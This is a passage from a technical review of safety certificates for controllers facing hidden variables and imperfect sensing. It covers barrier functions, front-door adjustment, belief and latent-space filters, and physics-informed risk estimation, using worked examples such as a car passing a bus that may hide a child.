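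This model cannot describe the careful driver in the example, who never carries on when there is a child. The driver's odds of carrying on are then zero, which no finite Γ allows. A developer who assumes a finite Γ is assuming that the driver sometimes carried on with a child present. Since the log contains no failures from carrying on, the developer would have to conclude that it is safe even then. With enough data, every finite Γ leads to the same wrong answer, that carrying on is safe with probability 1. If the driver had carried on in 5 percent of the passes with a child, a Γ of 7.2 would be large enough, and the log would contain some of the resulting failures.

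*Off-policy Predictive Control with Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Marmarelis, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) builds a limit on hidden confounding into model-predictive control, which chooses actions by predicting their consequences over the next few steps. In simulations, a well-calibrated limit appeared to help controllers earn higher rewards. This supports using the method for planning, but a safety certificate would also need a justification for the chosen limit.

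### Probabilistic invariance

Jing and Nakahira's certificate instead uses an unbiased estimate of the long-term safe probability and prevents the controller from reducing that probability. This restriction on the controller builds on probabilistic invariance, a technique that Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*.

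If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no controller can keep the state inside a set with certainty, and small risks at each moment add up over a long run. Wang and colleagues therefore apply the barrier condition to the safe probability itself, written F here. The controller may take only actions that satisfy

expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε))

This is the barrier inequality with F − (1 − ε) in place of h. With a linear α, F may fall while it is above 1 − ε, but at that level it must not fall on average. Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and the controller always satisfies the condition, the average of F over all possible runs never drops below 1 − ε. The controller needs to check only the immediate effect of each action, because F already accounts for the more distant future.

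The new method was tested on a system with a trap. The state is a single number x, which is safe at 1 or above, but below 1.5 the controls stop working and the system drifts towards failure. States between 1 and 1.5 are therefore safe but almost always irrecoverable. When each filter took the riskiest action it allowed, the new method kept the average safe probability near 0.8, while three earlier methods ended at zero because their conditions did not account for the trap. The new method also missed its target, which was 0.9 given the stated tolerance of 0.1.

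Like most certificates, the method needs the full state and a model of the system, and a hidden variable takes away both.

### The certificate for hidden variables

Jing and Nakahira adapt the idea to a system that moves in discrete steps and has a hidden variable. The designer chooses a reference policy π that uses only the visible state. V(x) is the probability that the system stays safe from visible state x to the end of the episode if π chooses every action. Q(x, u) is the same probability if the controller takes action u now and π chooses all later actions. Both depend on the number of steps left, which the notation omits.

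In reinforcement learning, V and Q normally stand for the total reward that a policy can expect. Jing and Nakahira turn a safe probability into an expected reward by freezing a run in its failed state once it fails, and giving a run a reward of 1 only if its state is safe at the last step. Since a frozen run cannot recover, a run receives the reward only if it was safe at every step, so the expected reward equals the safe probability. Developers can freeze each logged episode at its first failure and then use existing methods to estimate V and Q.

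The safety filter accepts an action if

Q(x, u) ≥ V(x)

Like the standard filter, it selects the accepted action closest to the proposal. Q(x, u) is the expected value of V at the next step, so the condition keeps V from falling on average. If V starts above 1 − ε, its average stays at or above that level throughout the episode.

At least one action always satisfies the condition, because V(x) is the average of Q(x, u) over the actions that π might take, and the largest Q cannot be below the average. This avoids a common problem with barrier functions, where a filter may find no permitted action. However, a permitted action can still be unsafe, because in an irrecoverable state every Q is zero and the filter accepts any action.

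Suppose the car has one bus left to pass and the reference policy brakes half the time. V is then 0.75, the average of 0.95 and 0.55. The filter accepts braking and rejects carrying on. If the developer took Q from the log without correcting it, the values would be 0.967 for braking and 1 for carrying on, and V would be 0.983. The filter would reject braking and force the car to carry on.

The certificate can only preserve safety that the reference policy already has. The example above has a V of 0.75, so it does not qualify for a guarantee at a tolerance of 0.2. A reference policy that always brakes would qualify with one bus, where its probability of staying safe is 95 percent, but not with ten, where that probability is only 60 percent. The condition is also stricter than the one in the earlier work. If V is 0.99, the filter rejects an action with a Q of 0.98, even though the tolerance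 would allow much more risk.

### Does the guarantee cover the whole episode?

Jing and Nakahira's objective is weaker than it may seem. For each step t, it requires the system to stay safe from t to the end with probability at least 1 − ε, assuming that the filtered controller acts before t and the reference policy acts from t onwards. A failure before t does not count if the system has recovered by then.

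Suppose a car breaks the speed limit once in every run, at one of ten steps chosen at random, and the reference policy never fails from a safe state. At any given step, the car is within the limit in 90 percent of runs, and the reference policy would keep it there. The car therefore meets the objective with a tolerance of 0.2, even though it breaks the limit in every run.

The proof bounds the probability of any violation during the episode by ε, which is stronger than the objective. It uses the frozen process, in which the final state is safe only if the run has never failed, so the bound at the last step covers the whole episode. A designer would normally want this guarantee from a certificate, and it needs no extra assumptions.

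### Removing the bias with a mediator

To estimate Q from confounded data, Jing and Nakahira use front-door adjustment, a method from causal inference. It requires a recorded variable, called a mediator, through which the action has its whole effect on the next state. The hidden variable may influence the mediator only through the choice of action.

Jing and Nakahira use the version that Shi and colleagues developed for sequences of decisions. Shi and colleagues' main example is a ride-hailing company deciding whether to recommend a discount programme to a customer. During storms and concerts, staff intervene to discourage orders, but the data do not record these events. The mediator is the discount the customer finally receives, which depends on the recommendation and the company's other promotions. Once the recommendation is fixed, the storm or concert does not affect the discount.

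For a mediator m, the formula gives the probability of the next state x′ when a controller chooses u without seeing the hidden variable:

Σ_m P(m | u) · Σ_u′ P(u′) · P(x′ | u′, m)

Every probability here is conditioned on the current visible state and estimated from the log. For each value of the mediator, the inner sum averages the outcomes over the operator's actions u′, weighted by how often the operator chose each one. This removes the link between the action and the hidden variable.

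The bus example has no mediator, but a fault in the car could create one. Suppose the fault swaps braking and carrying on in a random 10 percent of passes, and the log records both the driver's command and what the car did. The car then sometimes carries on although the driver pressed the brake. Two thirds of these cases involve a child, so only 40 percent end safely. The driver chose to carry on in 25 percent of passes and to brake in 75 percent. The inner sum for a car that carries on is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is correct even though the log does not record whether a child was present.

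The correction works because the fault made the car carry on towards a child, usually with a bad outcome. In general, the formula requires records of each relevant mediator value paired with each operator command. If the brakes always respond to the pedal, the log has no cases in which the driver pressed the brake and the car carried on, so the formula cannot be evaluated. Front-door adjustment can correct for an unrecorded danger, but it still requires data on what the risky manoeuvre does when the danger is present.

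This makes it hard to find a mediator for a vehicle. On a slippery road, the measured deceleration does not qualify, because the hidden grip affects it directly. Brake pressure does not depend on grip, but it follows the pedal so closely that the log would lack the necessary combinations of the two. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) instead uses proxies, which are observed variables that carry information about the hidden one. Air temperature, for example, might be a proxy for grip on an icy road. The certificate can use a Q from any of these methods if that method's assumptions hold.

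### The slippery-road simulation

Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate on a simulated car whose position and speed are whole numbers. At each step, the controller chooses an acceleration between −3 and 1. The hidden variable is how slippery the road is, from 0 to 3, which reduces the effect of both braking and accelerating. The car must obey a speed limit of 3 on the first four positions of every ten and 5 on the other six.

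The log comes from a simulated driver who can see how slippery the road is and brakes harder on slippery roads. At higher speeds, gentle braking is therefore recorded disproportionately on roads with good grip, so it looks more effective than it is. Each episode lasts ten steps, and the tolerance is 0.2. Jing and Nakahira ran 100 simulations of 100 trajectories for each of two filters, always choosing the highest acceleration that the filter allowed. Their own filter met the objective, but a barrier-function filter that used the biased statistics from the log did not.

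The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the bias. The barrier method comes from *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023). It requires the expected value of the barrier function h at the next step to be at least αh + δ, and a formula bounds the probability of failure within a given number of steps. Jing and Nakahira set α to 0.01 and δ to −0.5 and state that this guarantees their objective at a tolerance of 0.2.

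But with these settings and a maximum h of 1, the formula of Cosner and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 1.5 on the probability of failure, which is no guarantee. The condition also allows the expected value of h at the next step to be negative, and a negative h means an unsafe state. The baseline could therefore have failed even with perfect data. A more informative test would have compared the same filter with biased and unbiased values of Q.

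The simulation also leaves out the hardest part of the method, estimating Q from the log, because Jing and Nakahira gave their filter an unbiased Q. The force that reaches the simulated wheels could serve as a mediator if the car recorded it. However, the front-door formula needs cases in which the driver chose to accelerate and the wheels received full braking force, and the log would contain none because the force never differs from the command by more than 1.

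Small errors in Q can add up over many steps. If each estimate of Q may be wrong by one percentage point, the filter can accept an action that reduces the safe probability by two points. Over ten steps, the loss could reach 20 points, the entire tolerance. The filter would still find an acceptable action at every step, so its operation would not reveal the problem.

### Hidden variables that last

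The certificate assumes that the hidden variable at each step depends only on the visible state at that step, and not on earlier events. The simulation satisfies this by drawing a new slipperiness value at every step from a distribution that depends on the car's position. The assumption can fail on a real road, where ice can last for a whole journey and a child hidden behind a bus is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

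A log of single steps could look the same in two cases with very different probabilities of failure. Suppose a car fails to stop exactly when the road is slippery for four steps in a row, and the road is slippery half the time. The probability of failure over four steps is about 6 percent if each step is independent, but 50 percent if the road stays the same throughout.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) studies hidden variables that stay fixed for a whole trajectory, such as a medical condition missing from a patient's records. It assumes a limit on how strongly the variable can affect what happens next. The method of Marmarelis and colleagues also allows hidden variables with memory, but it too assumes a limit on their influence. To keep Jing and Nakahira's certificate, designers can add recent measurements to the visible state, such as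 how the car responded the last time it braked. This may be enough for a slippery road, because each use of the brakes provides information about the grip. It does not help with the child, who may not affect any measurement before stepping out.

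## Safety proofs for controllers that see estimates or images

In use, a controller has to estimate the state from sensor readings. Several theorems extend the barrier condition to this case by adding a margin for the estimation error. They hold as long as the error stays within a stated limit, so how far each proof can be trusted depends on the evidence for that limit.

### A limit on sensor error becomes a margin

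Suppose a robot approaching a wall must stay at least 2 m away. If x is the gap in metres, then h = x − 2. The robot sets its approach speed u directly, so h falls at the rate u. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition is u ≤ x − 2. At a gap of 5 m, the robot may approach at up to 3 m/s.

Suppose the robot has only an estimate x̂ of the gap, which may be wrong by up to 0.5 m. If x̂ is 5 m, the true gap may be as small as 4.5 m, where the speed limit is 2.5 m/s. The filter must therefore enforce u ≤ x̂ − 2 − 0.5. The robot then stops at x̂ = 2.5 m, where the true gap is between 2 and 3 m. Without the extra 0.5, it could approach until x̂ was 2 m and the true gap only 1.5 m.

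Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive the general condition. They consider systems in which h changes at a rate a(x) + b(x)u, where a(x) is the change without any action and b(x) is the effect of the action u. The ordinary barrier condition is a(x) + b(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0. Suppose that a, b and α(h) change by at most K_a, K_b and K_α per unit of change in the state. If the estimate is within ε of the true state, replacing x by x̂ changes the left side by at most ε(K_a + K_α + K_b|u|). The true state therefore satisfies the ordinary condition whenever the estimate satisfies

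a(x̂) + b(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(K_a + K_α + K_b|u|)

For the robot and the wall, a is 0 and b is always −1, so K_a and K_b are zero, K_α is 1, and the right side is ε. The last term matters when the effect of an action depends on the state. For example, if a car's speed estimate is wrong, its estimate of how much braking will help is also wrong, and the error grows with the braking force.

If ε is too large, no action satisfies the condition. The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the action, but real brakes have one. Dean and colleagues suggest letting the filter violate the condition at a high penalty so that it always returns an action, but the safety guarantee then no longer strictly applies. They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. When its pitch reading was off by a constant 0.2, the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed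 inside it with the robust filter.

The proof assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state, which rules out hidden variables. In the bus example, the lane looks clear for 80 m but a child is 12 m away, so the estimate is off by 68 m. A margin that covered this error would make the car drive down every such street as if a child stood 12 m ahead.

Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* that this assumption restricts such methods to cameras that view the robot and its whole surroundings from outside. They instead learn a barrier function that takes readings from a Lidar (a laser distance sensor) mounted on the robot. Their robot needs no map and can react to obstacles that move or appear, provided a new obstacle is not so close that the robot is immediately unsafe. A child who steps out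 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s is too close to meet this condition. The proof also does not account for sensor noise, and it requires readings that distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones.

### Barrier functions on beliefs

Many sensors have no firm limit on their error, though large errors are unlikely. Robots often handle this by computing a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. A Kalman filter, the standard tool, represents the belief by a mean and a variance and updates both with each sensor reading. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) defines the barrier function on the belief instead of the state.

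Their example is a drone that moves along a line towards a wall at position 2 and must have at most a 10 percent chance of being past it. If the belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the barrier function is

h = 2 − μ − 1.28σ

because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.28 standard deviations 10 percent of the time. With σ = 0.3, the mean may go up to 1.62. If σ grows to 0.5, the limit drops to 1.36 and the drone has to back away, even if it has not moved. In a hardware test, a drone measured only its velocity, so its uncertainty about its position kept growing. It moved towards the middle of its permitted region and stayed inside, although a person with a gamepad was trying to steer it out.

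Between sensor readings, the belief's mean and variance follow known equations, so the usual barrier proof applies. Each new reading makes the belief jump, and an unusual one can push it out of its safe set. With a prior variance of 0.3, a sensor-noise variance of 0.1 and a 99 percent safety requirement, the chance of this is up to 9 percent per reading. Vahs and colleagues add a further margin to reduce this chance. In 100 simulated runs past an obstacle, the robot collided once without the margin and never with it. Two earlier methods each had three collisions.

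This guarantee limits the risk at each moment, so the risk over a whole run can be higher. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, extend the guarantee to a finite period. They represent the belief by thousands of possible states, called particles, so the belief doesn't have to follow a normal distribution. One of their robots had to work out its position from its collisions with the walls. The proof treats the particles as independent samples from the true belief, an assumption that becomes accurate only as the number of particles grows.

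Both methods need a model of the system's motion, a model of what the sensors report in each state, and the size of the noise in each. If the true standard deviation of the drone's position is 0.6 but its software computes 0.3, a drone at the permitted limit has a 26 percent chance of being past the wall, not 10 percent. Vahs and colleagues leave such mismatches to future work. *Compositional Construction of Safety Controllers for Networks of Continuous-Space POMDPs* (2021) defines a barrier function on the state and its estimate together. This removes the need to know the estimator's accuracy in advance, but it requires a model of how both the state and the estimate evolve.

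A belief can include a hidden variable, such as whether a child is behind the bus. However, if the image is equally likely with and without a child, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of a child unchanged. The filter then relies entirely on the designer's prior, and more images of this kind cannot correct it.

### Proofs for controllers that work from images

Proving that a controller is safe is difficult when it maps camera images directly to actions, because the proof requires a description of every image the controller might receive. Engineers usually have good equations for how a vehicle moves, but none for how a street looks in every kind of light. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, replace the missing equations with a generative network. The network takes a state and a random vector, which represents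 lighting and other visual conditions, and produces an image that the camera might show.

The proof assumes that for every state and visual condition, some generated image is within a distance ε of the real one. From one initial state, verification software computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach in K steps if the controller could receive any image within ε of any generated image at each step. The initial state passes if every state in the set is safe. Because the calculation covers the worst image at every step, it also covers visual conditions that persist, such as a low sun throughout a journey.

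Ma and colleagues repeat the calculation for N initial states drawn at random from the conditions of use. If a fraction v of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new run stays safe for K steps is at least

v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

If all 1,000 initial states pass, the formula gives a lower bound of 95.7 percent on the pass rate, at 95 percent confidence. It is pessimistic in this failure-free case, where the 3/n rule also applies and would give 99.7 percent.

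The training method rewards controllers that are easy to verify and concentrates on initial states that are hard to verify. It produced controllers with stronger safety properties than existing methods did, both in simulations of aircraft taxiing, driving and drone flight and in lane following with a one-tenth-scale car.

In this proof, the visual condition can change the image but not the vehicle's motion. The framework therefore covers glare, but not a wet road that looks dry and lengthens the stopping distance. The assumption about the generator is also hard to establish, because it covers every possible real image and the evidence for it is a finite set of images. Ma and colleagues used 20,000 labelled images for each of the taxiing and driving simulators, and adapted the driving generator to the small car with 400 hand-labelled images.

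### The margin for errors in a learned model

Many robots now plan with a world model, a network that compresses observations into an internal state, called the latent, and predicts how actions will change it. (The software computes the numbers in this latent, so they aren't hidden the way a latent variable is.) A filter can apply a barrier function φ to the latent z, which helps when a condition is hard to write in terms of the physical state. Any guarantee proved for the latent must then also hold for the machine.

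Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculate the margin needed for errors in the predicted motion of the latent. Let γ be the largest difference between its predicted and actual rates of change, and let L be the most that φ can change per unit of z. If the filter enforces dφ/dt ≥ −αφ in the model, with α now a constant, the actual latent satisfies

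dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

At φ = −Lγ/α the right side is zero, so φ cannot fall any further. The designer therefore needs a margin of Lγ/α.

In their example, a vehicle must stay at least 4.5 m from another, and an unmodelled disturbance can change the distance at up to 1 m/s. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5 m, so the filter must keep the vehicles 5 m apart. In a simulation with the worst possible disturbance, the vehicle stayed at least 4.5 m away. The designers knew the limit on the disturbance and chose the latent by hand.

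The margin can be large with a learned latent, even when the model's error is small. Lutkus and colleagues also trained a latent for a cart that balances a pole and applied a similar stability theorem. An estimated model error of 0.018 per step led to a margin of 3.13 because the function they used was steep and decayed slowly. They note that they did not rigorously verify the theorem's conditions here. Steepness is a particular problem when designers build φ from a classifier that separates images of failures from safe images, since the classifier's output can jump between the two. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) derives an upper bound on the steepness of the resulting safety value that is proportional to the classifier's steepness.

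### States that share a latent

Even a perfect prediction of the latent can leave the machine unsafe, because the encoder may map safe and unsafe states to the same latent. The set of all states that map to one latent is called a fibre, and a filter that reads only the latent must treat every state on a fibre alike. Lutkus and colleagues therefore certify only latents whose fibres contain no unsafe state. If every fibre contains an unsafe state, their method cannot certify any latent.

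Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety can vary along a fibre. They choose a reference state x_z on each fibre and define the fibre defect as

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)]

where x ranges over all states on the fibre that the system can reach, and sup means the largest value or the limit that the values approach. If φ(z) is never larger than h(x_z), the true safety value satisfies

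h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D_max)

where D_max is the largest defect on any reachable fibre. The last expression is negative, so by itself it allows some violation. To guarantee safety, the designer has to subtract both margins from the barrier function and check that the filter can still find a permitted action everywhere.

Their small example has two variables, which could represent the power x₁ that a motor draws and its temperature x₂. The safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. The temperature rises at the rate x₁ − ax₂, where a is the cooling rate. The power stays at 0.5, the temperature starts between −0.5 and 0.8, and the reference state has a temperature of 0. The latent barrier is φ = 1 − x₁, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the motor's temperature.

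| Cooling rate a | Highest temperature | Fibre defect | Latent barrier | Lowest true h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | no limit | infinite | 0.5 | no limit |

The model predicts x₁ perfectly in every row, so γ is zero and checking its predictions would not reveal the danger. In the last row, no barrier function on the latent can guarantee safety, and no monitor that uses only latents and actions can detect the failure. Mootz and colleagues prove that this can happen when the latent contains no information about the missing variable, and that variable grows without limit and reduces h without limit as it grows. If the variable's effect on h levels off, a cautious certificate is still possible.

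They also trained 60 encoders for a simulated cart and pole, where safety meant keeping the cart on its track. Half had an extra training objective, to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent. This reduced the median estimated fibre defect from 0.803 to 0.032, or from about 1.6 m of cart position to 6 cm. The estimated margins left room for a guarantee with 29 of these 30 encoders and with none of the others. The average error in the latent's predicted motion was somewhat higher with the extra objective, so a developer who compared only this error might have chosen the wrong encoders.

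### What another encoder can recover

An encoder receives observations, not states, so if a bus hides a child completely, every encoder produces the same latent as it would without the child. If the child's feet are visible under the bus, the image differs by a few pixels from one without the child. An encoder might still drop this difference, because it was trained to predict the next latent and the feet barely affect that prediction. In their work on the conservatism of latent filters, Mootz and colleagues prove that a second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped, but not information that the observation never contained. Retraining could therefore help when the feet are visible, but handling a fully hidden child requires another sensor, an observation from another moment, or an assumption.

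As with the slippery road, observations over time help only if the hidden variable affects something that the sensors measure. Even then, if the effect is weak, measurement error can make the estimate useless in practice. Suppose the temperature x₂ in the motor example adds c times x₂ to the rate at which x₁ changes. In theory, software could then calculate x₂ by dividing the unexplained part of that rate by c. But if c is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate produces an error of 1 in the temperature. This changes h by 0.5, which equals the latent barrier's entire value in the example.

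Calculating a fibre defect requires the true state and a formula for safety, which developers often lack when working with images. For logs that only label outcomes as safe or unsafe, Mootz and colleagues propose measuring the overlap instead, which is the number of safe transitions that a coarse filter cannot separate from unsafe ones.

### Where the error limits come from

The limits in these theorems are meant to hold in every condition the system will meet, but developers usually estimate them from recorded data. Dean and colleagues make the dependence on data explicit with a simplified model of a learned estimator. In this model, the error at state x is at most

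Kr + s/√n

where n is the number of training examples within distance r of x, and K and s are constants. For illustration, let Kr be 0.1 m and s be 2 m. The robot approaching the wall then needs 25 nearby examples for its error limit of 0.5 m. With four examples the limit is 1.1 m, and with none there is no limit at all.

The theorem requires enough examples throughout the safe set, including near its boundary. Careful operators rarely go there, so their logs may have the fewest examples where the filter has to intervene. The formula also counts examples from nearby states without accounting for visual conditions. It assumes that a state always produces the same image, so a thousand examples from clear days don't show whether the filter works in fog.

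In the camera test by Dean and colleagues, a learned model estimated the Segway's position and pitch after training on 800 images that covered a regular grid of both. The Segway stayed in the safe set, but the largest error in the run was 0.201, slightly above the filter's assumed maximum of 0.2, even with a fixed camera and evenly spread training data.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, replace the assumed limit with a statistical one. They record complete runs in which they know both the true state and the estimate, and note the largest error in each. With 99 runs and a permitted failure rate of 5 percent, the limit is the 95th smallest of these errors. A new run stays within this limit at the sampled times with at least 95 percent probability, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded runs. To cover the time between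 samples, they also make an assumption about how fast the error can grow.

The 95 percent applies to all runs taken together, not to each kind of run. If 4 percent of runs are foggy, the limit could fail in all of them without violating the guarantee. If the robot then moves to a place where half the runs are foggy, the limit could fail in half of all runs. Suppose the wall robot's limit is 0.5 m but its camera overestimates the gap by 1.5 m in fog. The filter would stop the robot at an estimated 2.5 m from the wall, when the true distance is 1 m.

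Recording the runs is also difficult because someone has to measure the true state. This is easiest in a laboratory, in a simulator or on an instrumented track, where conditions are likely to be familiar. The runs must come from the robot with its final filter, since the filter changes where the robot goes and therefore which errors occur. But the filter's margin depends on the error limit, which is unknown until the runs are complete. A developer could choose a margin first, record runs with a filter that uses it, and check that the resulting error limit is no larger than the margin.

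## Long-term risk computed from safe data and known dynamics

A developer who knows a system's dynamics and the strength of the random disturbances acting on it can calculate the probability of a failure that has never happened. This is possible because a system that changes gradually must pass through safe states before it fails. Safe data show how the system behaves in those states, and the developer can use an equation to account for all the ways it could go on to fail.

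### A random walk that fails at zero

Suppose a quantity x, such as a robot's distance from a wall, changes randomly, and its change over a time T follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance T. The system fails when x reaches zero, and F(x, T) is the probability that it fails within time T.

To find F, imagine that in each short time dt the walk moves up or down by √dt with equal probability. The risk over a time T + dt is then the average of the risks at the two neighbouring points over the remaining time T:

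F(x, T + dt) = ½F(x + √dt, T) + ½F(x − √dt, T)

As dt shrinks to zero, this becomes

∂F/∂T = ½ ∂²F/∂x²

The same equation describes how heat spreads along a rod from its hot end. F is 1 at x = 0, where the system has already failed. When the time horizon is zero, F is 0 for every positive x, because the system has had no time to fail. As the horizon grows, risk spreads from the boundary into the safe states.

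A symmetry argument gives the solution. If a walk could continue after reaching zero, it would be equally likely to end above or below zero. The probability of reaching zero is therefore twice the probability of ending below it:

F(x, T) = 2Φ(−x/√T)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. From x = 3, the risk is 0.0027 over T = 1 and 0.32 over T = 9.

A hundred runs of length 1 would have a 76 percent chance of containing no failure, yet almost a third of runs of length 9 would fail. Even a developer who knew the short-run risk exactly could underestimate the longer one by treating the nine units of time as independent, each with a risk of 0.0027, which gives only 2.4 percent. That estimate is too low because the walk doesn't return to 3 after each unit of time, and some runs that are still safe at T = 1 are already close to zero.

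Safe runs help to determine the size of the noise and the absence of drift, both of which the formula depends on. Small errors in these matter most when the risk is low. If the standard deviation of the noise were 10 percent larger than assumed, the risk over T = 9 would rise from 0.32 to 0.36, but the risk over T = 1 would rise from 0.0027 to 0.0064, a factor of 2.4.

### The risk equation for a controlled system

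Wang, Chern and Nakahira (2024), in *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the equation for a general system under a fixed controller. For one variable it is

∂F/∂T = μ ∂F/∂x + ½σ² ∂²F/∂x²

Here μ is the rate at which x would change without noise, including the controller's effect, and σ is the size of the noise. Both can depend on x. With different boundary values, the same equation gives the safe probability, the probability of keeping a stated margin, or the probability that a system outside the safe set returns to it in time.

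The usual method solves such an equation on a grid of states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, put the typical limit at four or five variables, unless the problem has a special structure. The main alternative, the Monte Carlo method, simulates many runs and counts the failures. It works with any number of variables, but it estimates the risk for only one starting state at a time and needs many runs when failures are rare. Estimating the risk of 0.0027 with a standard error of 10 percent of that value would take about 37,000 runs.

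### Training a network to satisfy the equation

Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in a physics-informed neural network, which takes a state and a time horizon and returns a probability. They simulate runs from some states and record how often the event of interest occurs. Training then penalizes the network for differing from these frequencies and for violating the risk equation at a larger set of points. The second penalty needs no simulated outcomes, so it can cover states and horizons without data.

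Wang and colleagues' main test is a problem with a known exact solution, in which a variable starts outside the safe set and drifts towards it. They trained the network on horizons up to 8 and half the range of starting states, with 1,000 simulated runs per point, then tested it on horizons up to 10 and the full range of states. Its average absolute error was 0.003, compared with 0.015 for an ordinary network trained on the same data and 0.092 for a fitted smooth surface.

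The network also estimated the gradient, which is how the probability changes from one state to the next, much more accurately. Its average error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0278 for Monte Carlo estimates. The Monte Carlo error was larger because dividing the difference between two noisy estimates by a small distance magnifies the noise. Filters based on probabilistic invariance need this gradient to calculate how an action would change the safe probability.

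These results support extrapolation from one region to another, but not learning from data without events. The test measured recovery instead of failure, and the exact formula gives recovery probabilities of up to about 82 percent within the training region. The region labeled "rare" has an average recovery probability of 0.985, so even there the less common outcome occurs in 1.5 percent of runs. An average error of 0.003 would also be too large for many safety claims, since it exceeds the entire risk of the random walk over T = 1. The simulations and the equation used the same dynamics, so the test could not show the effect of a wrong model.

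### Does a small violation mean a small error?

The network's error at a given state comes from its error at the boundary, where the correct answer is known, and from the violation of the equation that builds up along the way there. The error is therefore at most the largest boundary error plus T times the largest violation. Wang and colleagues prove that an ordinary network, by contrast, can fit the data closely in one region and still be wrong by any amount elsewhere.

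Training measures only the average violation at sampled points. To bound the largest error from this average, Wang and colleagues also assume a limit on how sharply the network's output and its violation can change. Their bound shows that the error shrinks as training improves, but it does not give a usable number because it multiplies the violation by a factor that grows exponentially with the width of the region. In their one-dimensional test, this factor is more than 10¹².

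The difference between the average and the largest violation matters in practice. For the random walk, a network could return zero risk everywhere except in a thin layer beside x = 0, where its output climbs to 1. It would satisfy the equation exactly outside the layer. If randomly chosen check points all missed the layer, the developer would see almost no violation and conclude the system was safe. Hoshino and Nakahira warn that training on the equation alone can produce nearly trivial solutions of this general kind. They therefore train mainly on simulated runs at first and gradually increase the weight of the equation. This avoided the problem in a one-dimensional test with a known solution.

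### The best achievable safe probability

The risk equation above applies to one controller. A high risk at some state may mean that the state is irrecoverable or that the controller is poor. To tell these apart, a developer needs the maximal safe probability, the highest probability of staying safe that any controller could achieve from that state. If it is close to zero, the state is irrecoverable.

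Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, calculate the safe probability with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. They add the remaining time to the state and, like Jing and Nakahira, treat the probability as the expected value of a reward that a run earns only by staying safe to the end. This reward gives the learner little guidance because it comes only at the end. A penalty for violating the equation helps by linking each state's value to those of its neighbours and the boundary.

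In a test on an unstable system with two variables and a horizon of 2, training runs of length 1 or 1.5 were enough to estimate the safe probability over the full horizon accurately when the method used the equation. The shorter runs also led to fewer failures during training. Without the equation, shortening the runs made the estimates less accurate. The learner still failed at times during training, so the method reduces the need for failures but does not remove it.

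*Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (2024) applies the approach to a car that deliberately slides through a turn. The 2026 work extends it to a drifting problem with eight variables, including time, which is usually too many for a grid.

An error in the maximum is likely to make the system look too safe, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. This can make an irrecoverable state appear recoverable. Hoshino and Nakahira reduce this bias by training two networks and using the lower estimate. Their error bound also offers some protection when the learned controller is not the best possible. If the boundary error and the violation are small enough, the network's output is close to the learned controller's safe probability, which cannot exceed the maximum.

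### One network for many systems

A network trained for one set of dynamics has to be retrained when the machine changes, unless the network takes the changed parameter as an input. *Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems* (Wang, Romagnoli and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that can take the whole function μ and the limits of the safe set as inputs. The network returns the coefficients of a spline, a smooth curve or surface made of polynomial pieces. The designer can fix some coefficients in advance so that the boundary values are exact. The derivatives in the risk equation also have simple formulas, which speeds up training.

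In the first test, μ varied over time as a random mixture of sine waves. After training on ten such functions, the network estimated the recovery probability for ten new ones with an average relative error of 5.7 percent. A standard operator network without splines had an error of 15 percent.

The second test involved seven connected masses on springs, with 14 variables. The network's estimate of the safe probability differed by 0.0074 on average from a Monte Carlo estimate based on 10,000 runs. The network took 56 seconds, compared with 4,618 seconds for Monte Carlo and 2,080 seconds for a conventional equation solver. Training took another 3,999 seconds, so the network saves time over the solver only if the developer needs results for at least two systems.

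The motion of the masses splits into seven independent patterns of two variables each, and the experimenters defined the safe set by a separate limit on each pattern. The overall safe probability is therefore the product of seven simpler ones, so the network did not solve a 14-variable equation. This shortcut would generally fail if two particular masses had to stay a certain distance apart, because that requirement would involve several patterns at once.

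### Extrapolating without a trusted equation

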